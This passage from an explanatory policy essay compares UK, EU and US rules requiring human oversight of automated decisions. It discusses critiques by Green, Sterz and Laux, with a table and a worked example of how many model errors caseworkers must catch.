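The guidance is not law, and the ICO placed it under review after Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act may do more than the guidance to make organisations examine their reviewers' work. It treats a decision as based solely on automated processing if no human was meaningfully involved, and it entitles people affected by a significant decision of this kind to safeguards, including the chance to contest it. An office whose caseworkers approved every such decision unread would still have to provide these safeguards.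 To show meaningful involvement, an office would need evidence of what its caseworkers did, such as how long they spent on each claim and how often they disagreed with the model.

### How the rules compare

None of these rules contains all the parts of a pilot's or reactor operator's qualification.

| Rule | Who is covered | What must be shown | Who tests it | Whether it expires | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
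| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | That the design enables effective oversight | Depends on the product; no test of individual overseers | No fixed period for overseers | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| AI Act, Article 26(2) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Overseers' competence, training and authority | The deployer, by a method it chooses | No | The same maximum fine |
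| AI Act, Article 4 | Providers and deployers of AI generally | Measures that support literacy | Nobody has to test staff | No; the German regulator advises refreshers | No fine set in the Act itself; national penalties or liability possible |
| M-25-21 | US federal agencies using high-impact AI | Adequate training and assessment | The agency | No fixed period | The agency must stop using the system, unless it grants a waiver |
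| Directive 3000.09 | US armed services | Training in the system's capabilities and limits | Left to each service | Periodic review of training, no fixed period for individuals | No separate penalty |
| NIST MAP 3.4 | Any organisation that chooses to follow it | Processes for operators' proficiency | The organisation | No | None |
| ICO guidance | UK organisations whose staff make decisions with AI | Training, including on both kinds of bias | Nobody has to test staff | No | None for ignoring the guidance; fines for breaking data protection law |

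Two of the rules could require performance without being reworded. A regulator could decide that overseers lack "necessary competence" under Article 26(2) unless they catch a reasonable share of errors, and the budget office could define "assessment". Whether either should do so depends partly on whether people can provide the oversight these rules assume.

### Green's case against oversight rules

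In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made entirely by machines, some emphasised that officials must keep their discretion, and some demanded "meaningful" human involvement. Green argued that the evidence suggests people cannot perform this oversight, since they defer to wrong advice, override good advice and judge an algorithm's quality poorly. As a result, he argued, the policies legitimise flawed and controversial algorithms by giving a false sense of security.

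The second flaw follows from the first, as an example shows. Suppose that caseworkers deciding claims on their own get 4% wrong, and that a much faster model gets 10% wrong. If reviewers caught 90% of the model's errors and spoiled none of its correct answers, only 1% of decisions would be wrong, and the office could claim to be both faster and more accurate. If they caught 50%, then 5% would be wrong and claimants would be worse off than before. The break-even point is

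1 − (4 ÷ 10) = 60% of errors caught

If a law requires a human reviewer but doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors the reviewer catches, the office can assume the review works when it doesn't. Green adds that such a law also moves responsibility from the agency and the developer to frontline staff, a danger that Elish described as a moral crumple zone.

Green proposes replacing human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight, which has two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and provide empirical evidence that its proposed human oversight will work. The public could then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval. In the example, before using the model, the office would have to show that its caseworkers catch at least 60% of the errors.

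Green's claim that people cannot oversee automated systems may overstate the evidence. Participants in Beck and colleagues' annotation experiment did much better than they would have by accepting every suggestion, whereas the students in Skitka's study did only slightly better than their automated aid. People's ability to oversee a system seems to vary with the task and the design, which supports Green's demand for evidence in each case.

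*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sarah Sterz and colleagues, 2024) names four conditions for an overseer to succeed: the power to change the outcome, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. Article 26(2) requires authority and competence, which covers the first two fairly well. It covers self-control and intentions much less, although a tired or badly motivated reviewer can miss errors that she knows how to find.

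In reply, Johann Laux's *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposes keeping human overseers but designing the institutions around them on the assumption that they may be incompetent or have the wrong incentives. Its principles include requiring overseers to justify their decisions, having some decisions made collectively and limiting the length of overseers' mandates. A fixed-term mandate resembles an expiring qualification in that the person must earn the authority again.

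Green's objection also applies to his own alternative. A committee that reviews hundreds of proposals may approve them as automatically as a caseworker approves claims, and an agency can choose an experiment that makes its system look good. Approval before adoption would go out of date when the supplier changed the model, and a six-month public process cannot keep pace with monthly updates. Green's first stage could still work if the agency had to gather the evidence again after each important change. Testing whether a representative group of caseworkers catches deliberately planted errors would provide the right kind of evidence.

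The AI Act contains a limited version of that stage. Before first using most of the high-risk systems on the Act's list, public bodies will have to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights, describe how human oversight will work and notify the authorities. To simplify this, the amended Act requires the Commission's AI Office to produce a questionnaire template, along with an automated tool. But the caseworkers' office would only have to describe its oversight, not show that caseworkers catch any errors, and the public would have no vote on whether to use the model.
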